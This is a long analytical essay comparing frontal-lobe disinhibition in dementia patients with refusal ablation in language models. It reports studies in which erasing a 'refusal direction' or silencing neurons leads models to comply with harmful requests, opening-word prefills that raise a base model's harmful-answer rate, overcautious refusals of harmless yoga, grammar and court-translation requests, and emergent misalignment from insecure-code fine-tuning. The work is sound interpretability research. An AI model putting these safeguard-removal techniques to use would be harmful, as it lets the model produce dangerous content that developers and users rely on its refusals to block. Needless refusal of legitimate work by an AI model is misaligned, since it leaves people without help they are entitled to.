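The carers remembered the patients as about as agreeable and conscientious as other Italians before the illness. They had mainly been less outgoing and less open to new experiences. This did not support the researchers' suspicion that an antisocial personality makes people vulnerable to bvFTD. The patients' conscientiousness fell sharply with the illness, so their carelessness looks like a change rather than an exaggeration of a lifelong trait.

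This is some evidence against the idea that bvFTD merely amplifies a difficult character. It is much weaker evidence on whether the disease releases urges that were held in check, because the questionnaire describes how a person came across to someone else. A man who hides an urge to insult people will seem agreeable to his wife. Low agreeableness scores wouldn't have supported release either, since a man who had always insulted people had little restraint for the disease to remove.

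The agreeableness scores are also puzzling. The patients' average fell by only two points and stayed slightly above the reference sample's, although patients with bvFTD had far more disturbed behaviour than those with ALS on a separate symptom scale. If the questionnaire barely detected a loss of kindness after the disease began, it could also have missed unkindness that was already there.

Vinceti and colleagues acknowledge that carers may misremember, and that caring for someone may affect their answers. A wife whose husband has become offensive may remember him as kinder than he was, because of the contrast, or she may mistake his ordinary bad temper in the past for the beginning of the illness. The ALS group helps a little, because those carers had to remember just as far back, but most of them weren't living with such disturbed behaviour.

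Behaviour that seems to predate the illness may be an early symptom of it. *Diagnostic accuracy of research criteria for prodromal frontotemporal dementia* reports on 117 carriers of disease-causing mutations who were in an early phase, before full dementia. Of these, 21 (18 per cent) showed disinhibition, compared with 4 of 281 healthy people without a mutation (1.4 per cent). A family could easily mistake such early symptoms for character. Asking what the person was like 20 years ago reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the disease can begin many years before anyone notices. A stronger study would recruit mutation carriers while they were still well, ask them privately what they were tempted to do, and see whether those temptations predicted their later symptoms.

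### Patients who take up art

Some patients with frontotemporal dementia begin to paint or sculpt. For *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998), Bruce Miller and colleagues interviewed 69 patients about their visual abilities and found five (7 per cent) who had become artists early in the disease. In four of the five, the disease affected the anterior temporal lobes and spared the upper outer part of the frontal lobes. They had kept their visual skills while losing their language and social skills.

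In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2023), Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues searched the records of 689 patients seen in San Francisco over 17 years. Seventeen of them (2.5 per cent) had developed new artistic skills, produced much more art than before or changed their style. Two of the 17 were already artists and seven had some past interest in art, so only eight, about 1.2 per cent of all the patients, were new to it. The true figure may be higher, because records can miss a hobby that no doctor asked about. But healthy people also take up painting in their sixties, and Friedberg and colleagues did not measure how many do.

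New art was concentrated in semantic dementia, so spare time in later life can't fully explain it. Eight of the 120 patients with that disease made new art (6.7 per cent), compared with nine of the other 569 patients (1.6 per cent). The pattern also doesn't suggest that the frontal lobes normally hold back artistic urges, since new art was significantly less common in bvFTD than in semantic dementia. The artists weren't especially disinhibited either. Disinhibition affected 53 per cent of them and 75 per cent of 51 similar patients who made no new art, a difference that may be due to chance.

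Friedberg and colleagues propose that the shrinking regions normally suppress part of the occipital cortex, the visual area at the back of the brain. This part helps people imagine things and guide their hands. The researchers found it using a method closely related to lesion network mapping. They took the most shrunken 1 per cent of each patient's brain and looked for areas with negative connections to it in 175 healthy people. The same occipital region appeared for all 17 artists.

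It also appeared for 45 of the 51 patients who made no new art, and a direct statistical comparison found no difference between the groups. If the disease frees this region, it does so in most patients, and something else must determine who paints. Friedberg and colleagues suggest latent talent or a favourable environment. Van den Heuvel and colleagues' objection to lesion network mapping also applies here. Moreover, opposite activity in two regions doesn't prove that one inhibits the other.

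More direct evidence that other regions become more active comes from a woman with semantic dementia who happened to have two brain scans 14 months apart, one before she started painting and one after. Glucose use in her occipital region rose from the average for healthy people to about 0.8 standard deviations above it, while the frontal and temporal lobes declined. The increase might equally have been a cause or an effect of her painting. The researchers had no comparable scans from patients who did not take up art.

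"Talent" may be too generous a word for this art. Friedberg and colleagues found that two patients with semantic dementia sculpted generic animals without the features of any particular species. In *Portraits of Artists*, Miller and Hou (2004) describe patients as approaching their art compulsively. According to *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, other researchers have argued that the patients' cognitive deficits produce merely "pseudo-creative" behaviour.

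The physiotherapist in that essay collected shells and shiny scraps on long walks, and stitched or glued them to his hats, shoes and clothes. His neighbours saw him searching around dustbins. His wife decided to go along with it and encouraged him. His doctors think the disease disinhibited a brain system for self-initiated action, which let his desires show in his art. But a compulsion to collect, together with free time and his wife's encouragement, might have produced the same work.

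Compulsion and greater activity in surviving brain regions are compatible explanations. The essay cites a study by Ulugut and colleagues of patients with shrinkage in the right temporal lobe. Stronger connectivity in a relatively healthy network was associated with an intense focus on fixed interests, which for some patients meant art. The extra activity could explain why these patients persist with an activity, and the practice could explain why they get better at it. Comparing each patient's earliest pieces with later ones would help, because a fully formed talent should be visible from the start, while skill from practice should grow.

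A person may also turn to art when language becomes difficult. *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2000) compared 12 patients who had gained or kept musical or visual abilities with 46 who had not. The 12 did better on visual tasks but worse on verbal ones. The woman with two scans took up painting only after she began to have trouble finding words.

This is decent evidence that the patients had a capacity for art which the disease spared, but poor evidence that they had been holding back a wish to paint. The seven with a past interest in art are the most likely exceptions, though even they may have been busy with other things. The physiotherapist's wife said that the disease "released something new", but on the release account, whatever is released must have been there before the illness.

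### Changed beliefs and tastes

In *Neuroanatomy of the self*, Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) looked for dramatic changes in political, social or religious values among 72 consecutive patients with frontotemporal dementia. A social psychologist read the patients' charts and found such changes in seven. In six of the seven, the worst damage was in the right frontal lobe. Only one of the other 65 patients had that pattern.

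The American Academy of Neurology's *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image* (2001) describes two of Miller's patients. An estate agent who had worn designer clothes and dined in French restaurants switched to cheap clothes, gaudy beads and fast food. A 40-year-old man who had held puritanical views about sex became tolerant and experimental, and urged his children to adopt his new philosophy.

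The man had been tight-fisted and short-tempered, and the disease made him relaxed and easy-going. If it was releasing his drives, his temper should have got worse. This counts against reading the change in his sexual views as release, even though puritanism looks like a restraint and sex is a drive. The estate agent might always have preferred hamburgers and eaten French food for show, or her tastes may have changed, as food preferences often do in this disease.

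Miller and colleagues conclude that the right frontal lobe helps to maintain ideas about oneself that a person has already learned. They don't describe the new values as hidden ones. Their conclusion resembles the competition account of Munakata and colleagues, in which goals need continuing support. When a belief loses that support, an old temptation may replace it, but so may something the patient has just heard on the radio.

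The direction of the changes could help decide between these explanations. If the disease releases drives that were held in check, strict people should become lax much more often than the reverse. If patients convert to demanding religions about as often as they abandon them, the disease is more likely to be weakening commitments of every kind. Seven patients are too few to compare these rates.

### Whether he still seems the same person

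Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage", and families of people with dementia often say something similar. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses of patients, recruited through online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), Alzheimer's disease (114) or ALS (58).

| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
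|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger, from 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life, from 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life to a similar degree, so severity alone doesn't explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed. Strohminger and Nichols found that change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of lost identity, with a standardised effect of 0.73. Language problems had a much smaller effect (0.15), and memory loss and depression had no measurable effect. However, the same person rated the patient's morals and identity, so an especially distressed relative may have given extreme answers to both.

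These answers are weaker evidence against release than they first appear. A wife who believed that the disease had exposed her husband's real nature should say that he is the same person underneath, but she can't see what he used to hold back any better than a doctor can.

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, showed that such judgements also depend on whether the change is for the better. He gave 140 people a fictional version of Gage's accident. In one version a kind man who enjoyed helping people became cruel and enjoyed harming them, and in the other a cruel man became kind. Participants rated the man from 1 (definitely still the same person) to 7 (the original man no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he got better, a modest difference, though the change was the same size in both stories. Both averages are on the "same person"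 side of the scale, so most participants probably did not think the accident had replaced him.

Neither story describes a hidden motive, so participants had no more reason to think that the cruel man had been suppressing kindness than that the kind man had been suppressing cruelty. Yet they were more inclined to see the improved man as the same person. Tobia suggests that friends of an improved Gage might have said he had finally realised his good self. If people tend to count good traits as part of someone's true self, they will think a welcome change shows who he really was and an unwelcome one is foreign to him. Their judgement reflects what they value in a person and is not evidence of what he wanted before the accident.

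Some participants may also have meant only that the man was very different. According to *The moral self and moral duties*, which reports a related experiment, this kind of design can't completely separate judgements of similarity from judgements of identity.

The physiotherapist's wife judged two effects of his disease in opposite ways. She thought he was "becoming someone unfamiliar" when he made sexual jokes, drank and neglected himself, yet she saw in his decorated hats a part of him that was still trying to express itself. She may have been right about both, but she could easily have said the same if he had secretly longed to make crude jokes all his life and had never thought about hats.

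This tendency also makes relatives' accounts of a patient's earlier personality less reliable. A carer who regards kindness as the patient's true character may remember the patient as kinder than they were.

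## Language models with the refusal direction removed

Relatives have to remember what a patient was like before the illness, and their memories may be wrong. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because developers often release versions from both before and after the training that teaches a model to refuse requests, so researchers can examine the earlier version directly. They can also give the later version the same requests with and without the refusal direction removed.

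### From base model to chat model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the predictions more accurate. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a sermon or a threatening letter because its training text contained all three, but which hasn't been trained to answer questions. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a base model given a question is likely to produce another question instead of an answer.

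A chat model is the same model after further training, called fine-tuning. Developers train it on example conversations, or have people compare its replies and then train it to produce more of the kind they preferred. It learns to follow most instructions and to refuse some, such as requests for help with a crime. Fine-tuning generally uses far less text than pretraining, so most of a chat model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining. The model could write the threatening letter before anyone trained it to refuse. This alone shows only that it is able to write the letter, just as almost any adult is able to undress in the street.

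### What a direction is

While a model processes a request, it represents each word as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and revises the list over dozens of steps. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A combination of many numbers often has a clear meaning, though a single number seldom does. A direction is a fixed way of combining the numbers into one score.

Suppose each request produced three numbers instead of thousands, and its score was the first number plus the second minus the third. A request that produces 4, 3 and 1 scores 6, and one that produces 1, 2 and 3 scores 0. In geometry, three numbers fix a point in a room, and the score measures how far that point lies along a particular line, which is why theTERM "direction" is used. If harmful requests nearly always score high and harmless ones low, this direction separates them.

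A direction can separate two kinds of request without affecting what the model does, just as a thermometer can distinguish hot days from cold ones without changing the temperature. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers change the score along it, leave the rest of the model's activity as it was, and see whether the model behaves differently. They can raise the score for every request, or erase it so that it no longer differs between requests.

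### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues did both in 13 chat models whose weights the developers have published. The models had from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased one direction, the models largely stopped refusing.

Adding the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When someone asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not help and that yoga could be dangerous. It also refused to list some verbs in the present continuous, and its reply called this illegal and unethical.

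Erasing the refusal direction might stop refusals simply by damaging the model, but damage wouldn't explain why strengthening the same direction makes a model refuse to discuss yoga. The yoga result therefore makes the erasure result more convincing. Erasure also did more than block stock phrases, since an altered Llama 3 model still wrote out a standard refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to repeat one.

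A model that no longer refuses may still give harmless answers. Removing the refusal direction can't add knowledge the model never had. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that there is none. Another answered a request for a bomb tutorial with baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb.

Written instructions also restored some refusals. The altered Llama 2 models complied with harmful requests much less often when given their developer's standard opening instructions, which prohibit harmful or unethical content. So at least part of the ability to refuse survived in these models. The same instructions made little difference to two altered Qwen models. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to opening instructions of every kind, though the reason is unclear.

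### What the base model already had

Arditi and colleagues also measured the refusal direction in the base versions of four models. Harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low, much as in the chat versions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base models already had.

The claim that base models do not refuse harmful requests now looks too strong. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite work by Connor Kissane and others that found substantial refusal in base models. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured how strongly a Qwen model favoured words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", over words that open a compliant reply, such as "Sure". The base model favoured refusal by about 4 points on their scale, and the chat model by about 16. Liu, Li and Wu suggest that the developers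 had filtered the pretraining text for safety. The many refusals in ordinary writing may also contribute.

The direction in base models may therefore represent something like harm, which fine-tuning later connected to refusal, or it may be a weak tendency to refuse, which fine-tuning strengthened. Either way, the direction exists before fine-tuning, but what a chat model loses when it is removed depends on which interpretation is correct.

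Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning reuses what the base model already has. Liu and colleagues compared the weights of the base and chat versions of the same Qwen model. Every change large enough to register was in the attention system, which moves information between words, and none was in the 50 neurons (small computing units) that their method had picked out. Fine-tuning appears to have sent new signals through existing neurons, although changes too small to register may also have mattered.

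### Whether the model still registers harm

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the refusal direction means, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". If it does, a model without it can no longer detect that a request is harmful. If it represents only refusal, the altered model may detect the harm and answer anyway, much as many patients with frontotemporal dementia can state the rule they break.

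In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They recorded it at the last word of the user's request and again just before the reply, after the fixed markers that follow every request. The most useful cases were harmful requests the models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. At the end of the request, the activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while just before the reply it mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

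The researchers derived a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. Strengthening either could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't use ordinary requests to tell whether the two had different functions. Instead, they used a reply-inversion test, in which they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. A model that detects harm normally refuses, but here it has to answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement. It has to answer "No" only to harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room.

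| Request | Change to the model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Harmfulness strengthened | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal strengthened | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Refusal weakened | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness weakened | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal weakened | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

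Steering the model along the harmfulness direction changed whether it judged the request harmful, but strengthening the refusal direction mostly did not. If the refusal direction simply represented harmfulness, strengthening it would have changed that judgment too. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts.

The last row bears most directly on removing refusal, but it is less decisive than it looks. When the researchers weakened refusal on harmless requests, the answer moved towards "Certainly", although the requests presumably did not now seem harmful to the model. The refusal direction apparently affects whether the model chooses agreeable or negative words. On a harmful request, that push towards "Certainly" could hide a fall in the model's estimate of harm. Neutral answers, such as A and B, would make a cleaner test.

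Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant replies. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its harmfulness signal at the end of those requests hardly changed. Removing refusal by fine-tuning, like erasing a direction, left the model still representing the requests as harmful.

The signal is far from perfect even in unaltered models. Zhao and colleagues used it to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly.

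| Model | Harmful requests it had answered: signal indicated harm | Harmless requests it had refused: signal indicated no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59% | 79% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 55% | 92% |

When Llama 2 answered a harmful request, it had nearly always represented the request as harmful. The other two models had not done so in over 40 per cent of such cases, so those replies may reflect a failure to recognise harm rather than a failure to refuse. Some tricks for getting round refusals mostly suppress the refusal signal, while persuasive rewording sometimes lowers the harmfulness signal too.

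Court documents are further evidence that refusal depends on more than harm. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked open models to translate and summarise passages from rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, most of them about sexual offences. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, refused 13.6 per cent of translations into French and 1.9 per cent into German. The passages described the same crimes, so a difference in harm cannot explain the gap. The researchers suspect that developers had applied safety training unevenly across languages.

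### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some of the requests were harmful, some were too vague to answer, and some made sense only if the model had a body or an ability it lacked. One kind was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

Each of the 11 kinds had its own direction. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, most pairs of directions in one Gemma model scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Yet strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.

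The directions differed in how they made the models refuse. One made them stress that they weren't human, another made them briefly express confusion, and others led them to mention harm or the law. Joad and colleagues then used a tool that breaks a model's activity into simpler components. Some components were involved in every kind of refusal, while many others were specific to a particular subject or style.

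Removing the direction for harmful requests largely ended refusals of those requests, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction drawn from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal had a much broader effect, which supports the idea that they share a component. Refusing an unanswerable question may not be a restraint, since the model has no good answer to hold back.

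Weakening refusal can also lead a model to deflect, avoiding the question without formally refusing. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked a Gemma model questions about itself, such as what its system prompt was (the developer's opening instructions, which users normally don't see). Normally 65 per cent of its replies were formal refusals and 35 per cent were deflections. After the researchers suppressed components associated with such questions, 40 per cent were refusals, 50 per cent were deflections and 10 per cent were neither. The model refused less often but disclosed little more than before.

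The researchers tested this on only 10 to 20 questions, so the percentages are rough, and questions about a system prompt aren't dangerous like requests for weapons. But they saw a similar shift with harmful requests. When they suppressed harm-related components late in the model's processing, some replies changed from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. Counting only standard refusal phrases would therefore overstate the loss of restraint.

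Refusals and warnings can also occur separately in unaltered models. In the court study, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, refused 14.7 per cent of the summaries but never added a disclaimer to its work. Gemma 4 refused almost nothing but added disclaimers to 26.5 per cent of its translations.

Wuhrmann and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.3, which had produced both refusals and disclaimers. It stopped refusing the court's requests, but its disclaimers fell only from 7.9 to 5.1 per cent of replies. Whatever generates the disclaimers must therefore depend only partly on that direction. Part of the drop might even be due to chance, since refusals and disclaimers vary between attempts at the same request, though the study averaged three attempts at each.

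### Opposition circuits

Liu and colleagues theorize that fine-tuning opposes tendencies from pretraining through a mechanism they call an "opposition circuit". A pretrained model tends to go along with requests, and fine-tuning adds a signal that counters this tendency when a request is harmful. Removing that signal should bring the tendency back. Whether the tendency is anything like a drive is a separate question.

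Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion weights, has 350,208 neurons. Silencing the 50 that contributed most to refusal cut the model's preference for words that begin a refusal by more than half, while silencing 50 random neurons hardly changed it.

These neurons were probably not all that kept the model from complying with harmful requests. Silencing them changed the form of 80 per cent of its replies to 520 such requests, but the model gave harmful answers to only three, and even those included disclaimers. In 57 per cent of cases, it replaced a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Another 18 per cent became hedged replies that were hard to classify.

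The warnings continued even after the researchers silenced 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the refusal formula is a thin layer over a much sturdier tendency to warn people, which they think comes from pretraining. On this view, the pretrained model had at least two relevant tendencies, one to go along with requests and one to object to harmful ones, and silencing the 50 neurons mostly brought out the second.

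A smaller test by the same researchers suggests the opposite. Of the 16 harmful requests they had used to find the neurons, the unaltered model refused 14. With the 50 neurons silenced, it complied with 12 of those 14. The two tests may have used different standards. Replies in the smaller test were only about 40 to 50 words long, so an answer that began without refusing might have counted as compliance even if a warning would have followed. Until someone checks this, the figure of three in 520 is somewhat uncertain.

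This also contrasts with the results of Arditi and colleagues, whose altered models often did produce harmful content. The 50 neurons may supply only part of the signal along the refusal direction, while erasing the direction removes contributions from everywhere in the network. The models also differed, and Qwen3-4B may have a stronger tendency to warn. Researchers could separate these explanations by making both changes to the same model.

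The result for 50 neurons doesn't hold for every model. Among the 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested, silencing the top neurons reduced the preference for refusal by 61 per cent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 per cent in a small Llama 3.2 model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B. Other work has traced refusal in Llama 2 to the attention system instead.

The theory does better at predicting which behaviours depend on a few neurons. Liu and colleagues examined eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Silencing neurons strongly affected two, refusing harmful requests and resisting false claims. In both, fine-tuning opposes a habit from pretraining. Silencing had no effect on the other six, which included arithmetic, factual recall and the choice between English and Chinese. But this opposition wasn't enough on its own, because the signal also had to run through these neurons rather than the attention system.

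In a smaller Qwen model, silencing neurons had opposite effects on two tests of resistance to false claims. In the first, the researchers challenged the model's correct answers by asking "Are you sure?" and proposing a wrong one. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions, but on none after they silenced 20 neurons. The second test put false claims in a user's first message. The model originally corrected about half of 200 such claims, and silencing 10 neurons stopped it from correcting them. If the neurons simply opposed a habit of agreeing with people, silencing them should have made the model give in more often in both tests.

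Liu and colleagues think the neurons make the model second-guess what it has just read, whether that is the user's false claim or its own correct answer. A simpler explanation might be that silencing them makes the model more likely to begin with "Yes", which means standing firm when a user asks "Are you sure?" but agreeing when a user says that the capital of France is London. In the London example, the altered model said "Yes, that is correct", but still gave the right answer, explaining that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France.

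### Side effects

A lesion is easier to interpret if it affects only one behaviour, and erasing the refusal direction is fairly precise in this sense. Arditi and colleagues gave the altered models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and most scores barely changed. The clearest exception was one Qwen model, which lost 6.3 points on a test of school mathematics.

All 13 models scored lower on one test, TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The drops ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. An unaltered Llama 3 model replied that there is no conclusive evidence that they are. The altered version also noted the lack of proof, but then suggested why governments might hide the truth.

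TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects that chat models often treat with caution. The altered models may therefore have become less likely to reject a false assumption, without losing any knowledge. They still rejected some, as in the reply about the flat Earth. Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 became less truthful after they removed refusal, although its general abilities remained largely intact. The model also became much more willing to comply with harmful requests outside the court's work.

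Altered models can also describe their own behaviour wrongly. Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a list of five requests and asked which it should accept. Both the original and the altered version marked a detective story and a list of sights in Paris as acceptable, and rejected the other three, including instructions for a petrol bomb. But the altered version gave reasons that made little sense, such as rejecting the petrol bomb request because it was "a factual question" and not a creative one.

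This is a single example, but it fits the idea that much of what a model learned about which requests to refuse remains after the refusal direction is removed. It is also a reason not to rely on an altered model's descriptions of how it would behave.

### Which models the evidence covers

All these experiments used open models, and most of the detailed work on mechanisms used small ones. Zhao et al. and Joad et al. used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and Khindkar and Povarova used two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. Only Arditi et al. and Wuhrmann et al. altered models as large as 70 billion. Joad et al. make no claim about models that large, where more elaborate internal mechanisms might keep the different kinds of refusal further apart.

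None of the studies altered a closed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Arditi and colleagues warned in 2024 that their findings might not apply to such models or to later ones. Erasing a direction requires access to a model's weights or internal activity, so outside researchers can't easily check whether one direction also controls refusal in these models unless the developer grants that access or publishes its own tests.

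## Where the comparison between brain damage and refusal ablation holds and fails

Refusal ablation resembles frontal brain damage in that a small change seems to remove a restraint, and bad conduct follows. A chat model may explain how to make a petrol bomb after researchers erase one direction in its activations, much as a courteous man may insult his neighbours after a frontal injury.

The comparison is strongest as an argument about training. Pretraining gives a model many tendencies, some of them harmful. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to refuse, which hides the harmful tendencies without removing them. Refusal ablation, which removes the refusal direction, exposes them again, just as frontal damage exposes a patient's urges on the release account. If this is right, a chat model's good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do without its refusals.

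The argument needs four premises:

1. The behaviour existed before the control did.
2. The control is separate from the rest of the system.
3. Removing the control leaves the rest intact.
4. What appears is a drive, which the person or model pursues without prompting.

### Whether the behaviour came before the control

In people, the grasp reflex is the best example of a behaviour that existed before the brain began to inhibit it. The evidence that adult misconduct after brain damage has the same history is much weaker. With language models, however, researchers can examine the version that existed before refusal training.

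*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared directions in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Similarity was scored on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. After only 1,000 steps of pretraining, the directions that separate moral from neutral text already scored 0.87 against their fully trained form, and by the end of pretraining they scored 0.999. Fine-tuning shifted them once, to 0.76, after which they remained stable. The refusal direction scored only 0.155 against the base model's own direction for the same kind of request, about twice the level expected by chance. Fine-tuning apparently built most of the refusal mechanism after the model had already acquired the moral knowledge.

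This result can be true even though Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction already separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. A direction can separate two groups of requests quite well without being the one that separates them best.

OLMo-3, then, acquired the knowledge before the control. But the argument holds only if a harmful disposition also came before the control, and a base model's ability to write a threatening letter is not a harmful disposition.

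### Whether the control comes away cleanly

Brain damage seldom removes only one function. Tumours and strokes cut fibres that pass through the damaged area, and bvFTD destroys a good deal of tissue. EVR, who kept his social knowledge but could no longer manage his life, is one of the few patients whose loss was nearly as selective as the argument requires.

Refusal ablation is more precise than brain damage. In OLMo-3 it cut the refusal rate from 25 per cent to zero, while the model's score for moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The starting rate was low, so there wasn't much refusal to remove. But Zhao and colleagues found that models can still represent a request as harmful after they stop refusing it. Like EVR, these models keep knowledge that no longer governs what they do.

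It is less clear that the intact model was using this knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activity between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how much the swaps changed its tendency to refuse. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, and about three quarters of what influenced it lay outside the moral directions. EVR's social knowledge presumably guided his conduct until he fell ill, whereas the intact OLMo-3 seems to have made little use of its broader moral knowledge in refusing. That may not be true of every model, since refusal in Llama 3.1 appeared to draw on much more moral content.

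Liu and colleagues' work on opposition circuits also supports the analogy. It suggests that fine-tuning can oppose an earlier tendency to go along with requests without erasing it, although that tendency is not the same as wanting to do harm.

### What the altered model seeks

If ablation released a drive to do harm, the model should look for chances to act on it. The standard experiments can't show whether it does, because they only record whether the altered model complies with harmful requests. A model that explains how to make a bomb when asked may still answer a request for a cake recipe with an ordinary recipe.

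In the invented sum used for patients, a person acts if his urge exceeds his concern and restraint combined. In an altered model, by contrast, the urge comes from the user's request, so removing the restraint makes a difference only when a user has supplied the motive. Suppose the urge to describe a bomb is 4 when a user asks for one and 0 when a user asks about cakes. If concern and restraint are both 0, the urge exceeds them only in the first case, so the model describes a bomb only to the first user.

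Ablation may therefore release instruction-following, the tendency to do what the user asks. This is a problem for the analogy because instruction-following is largely a product of training. Fine-tuning teaches a model both to answer and to refuse, so removing refusal leaves the trained tendency to answer in place. In Jackson's account, the released functions were older and cruder than the ones that had held them back, but instruction-following is about as recent as refusal and no cruder.

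Utilization behaviour, in which patients use whatever someone puts in front of them, is a closer clinical parallel to refusal ablation than a released sexual or aggressive urge, because an object prompts the patient much as a request prompts the model. But the patient learned to use objects such as spectacles long before his injury, whereas a developer may have taught the model to answer questions and to refuse them in the same weeks.

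A defender of the analogy can reply that the earlier tendency is a base model's tendency to continue any text. That tendency predates refusal, and fine-tuning may have built instruction-following from it.

But the same readiness would make a base model finish a sermon as well as a threatening letter. A drive towards harm should make harm more likely across many situations, including ones that don't call for it, whereas the effect of a readiness to continue anything depends on the text. The reply would be stronger if base models tended towards harm even when the text didn't lead them either way. To test that, researchers have to choose how the model's answer begins, and that choice greatly affects the result.

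### How the opening words change a base model's answers

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of OLMo-3 on 200 unsafe requests. They wrote the first few characters of each reply and let the model continue, without changing its weights. The answers were harmful 42.4 per cent of the time when the reply opened with "Okay" and a comma, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when it opened with a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay".

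After the opening "Okay" and a comma, the model might go straight into instructions. After the full stop and blank line, it tended to reason about the request first, and it called one request "a serious and illegal question". A third opening, "I'm sorry", made it refuse unsafe requests but also harmless ones, such as how to stop a Python program.

The researchers trace such effects to associations in the training data. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the worked-out reasoning that OLMo-3's developers added late in pretraining. To test whether such an association can cause the behaviour, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model. When its reply opened with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken", the retrained model correctly answered 37.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, up from 2.4 per cent. They did not run this test on harmful requests, so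 their explanation of the refusal results is partly inference.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning covers up a single hidden character. Whether that character was malicious or conscientious, a comma should not lead it to give harmful answers to two fifths of unsafe requests if a full stop and a blank line prevent them. More plausibly, the base model can continue a request in many ways, and the opening helps to select one.

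One could still let the model choose its own openings and measure its average rate of harmful answers. That average would be a real fact about the model and useful for comparing models. But because it combines such different behaviours, we could learn little from it about the model's underlying character. People's conduct also varies with circumstances, but it seldom varies this much with details as small as punctuation.

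The finding also suggests that refusal ablation may work partly by changing how a reply begins. If ablation makes a reply more likely to begin with "Sure" than with "Sorry", part of the harmful answer may follow from that opening. Researchers could test this by giving intact and altered models the same opening words. However, the effect of opening words may be unusually large in OLMo-3, because its training data repeatedly pair similar openings with reasoning. The team looked for an opening that improved reasoning in Llama 3.1 and found none.

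### Models that volunteer harm

Some altered models do give harmful answers that nobody requested, but researchers create these models by training them further. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

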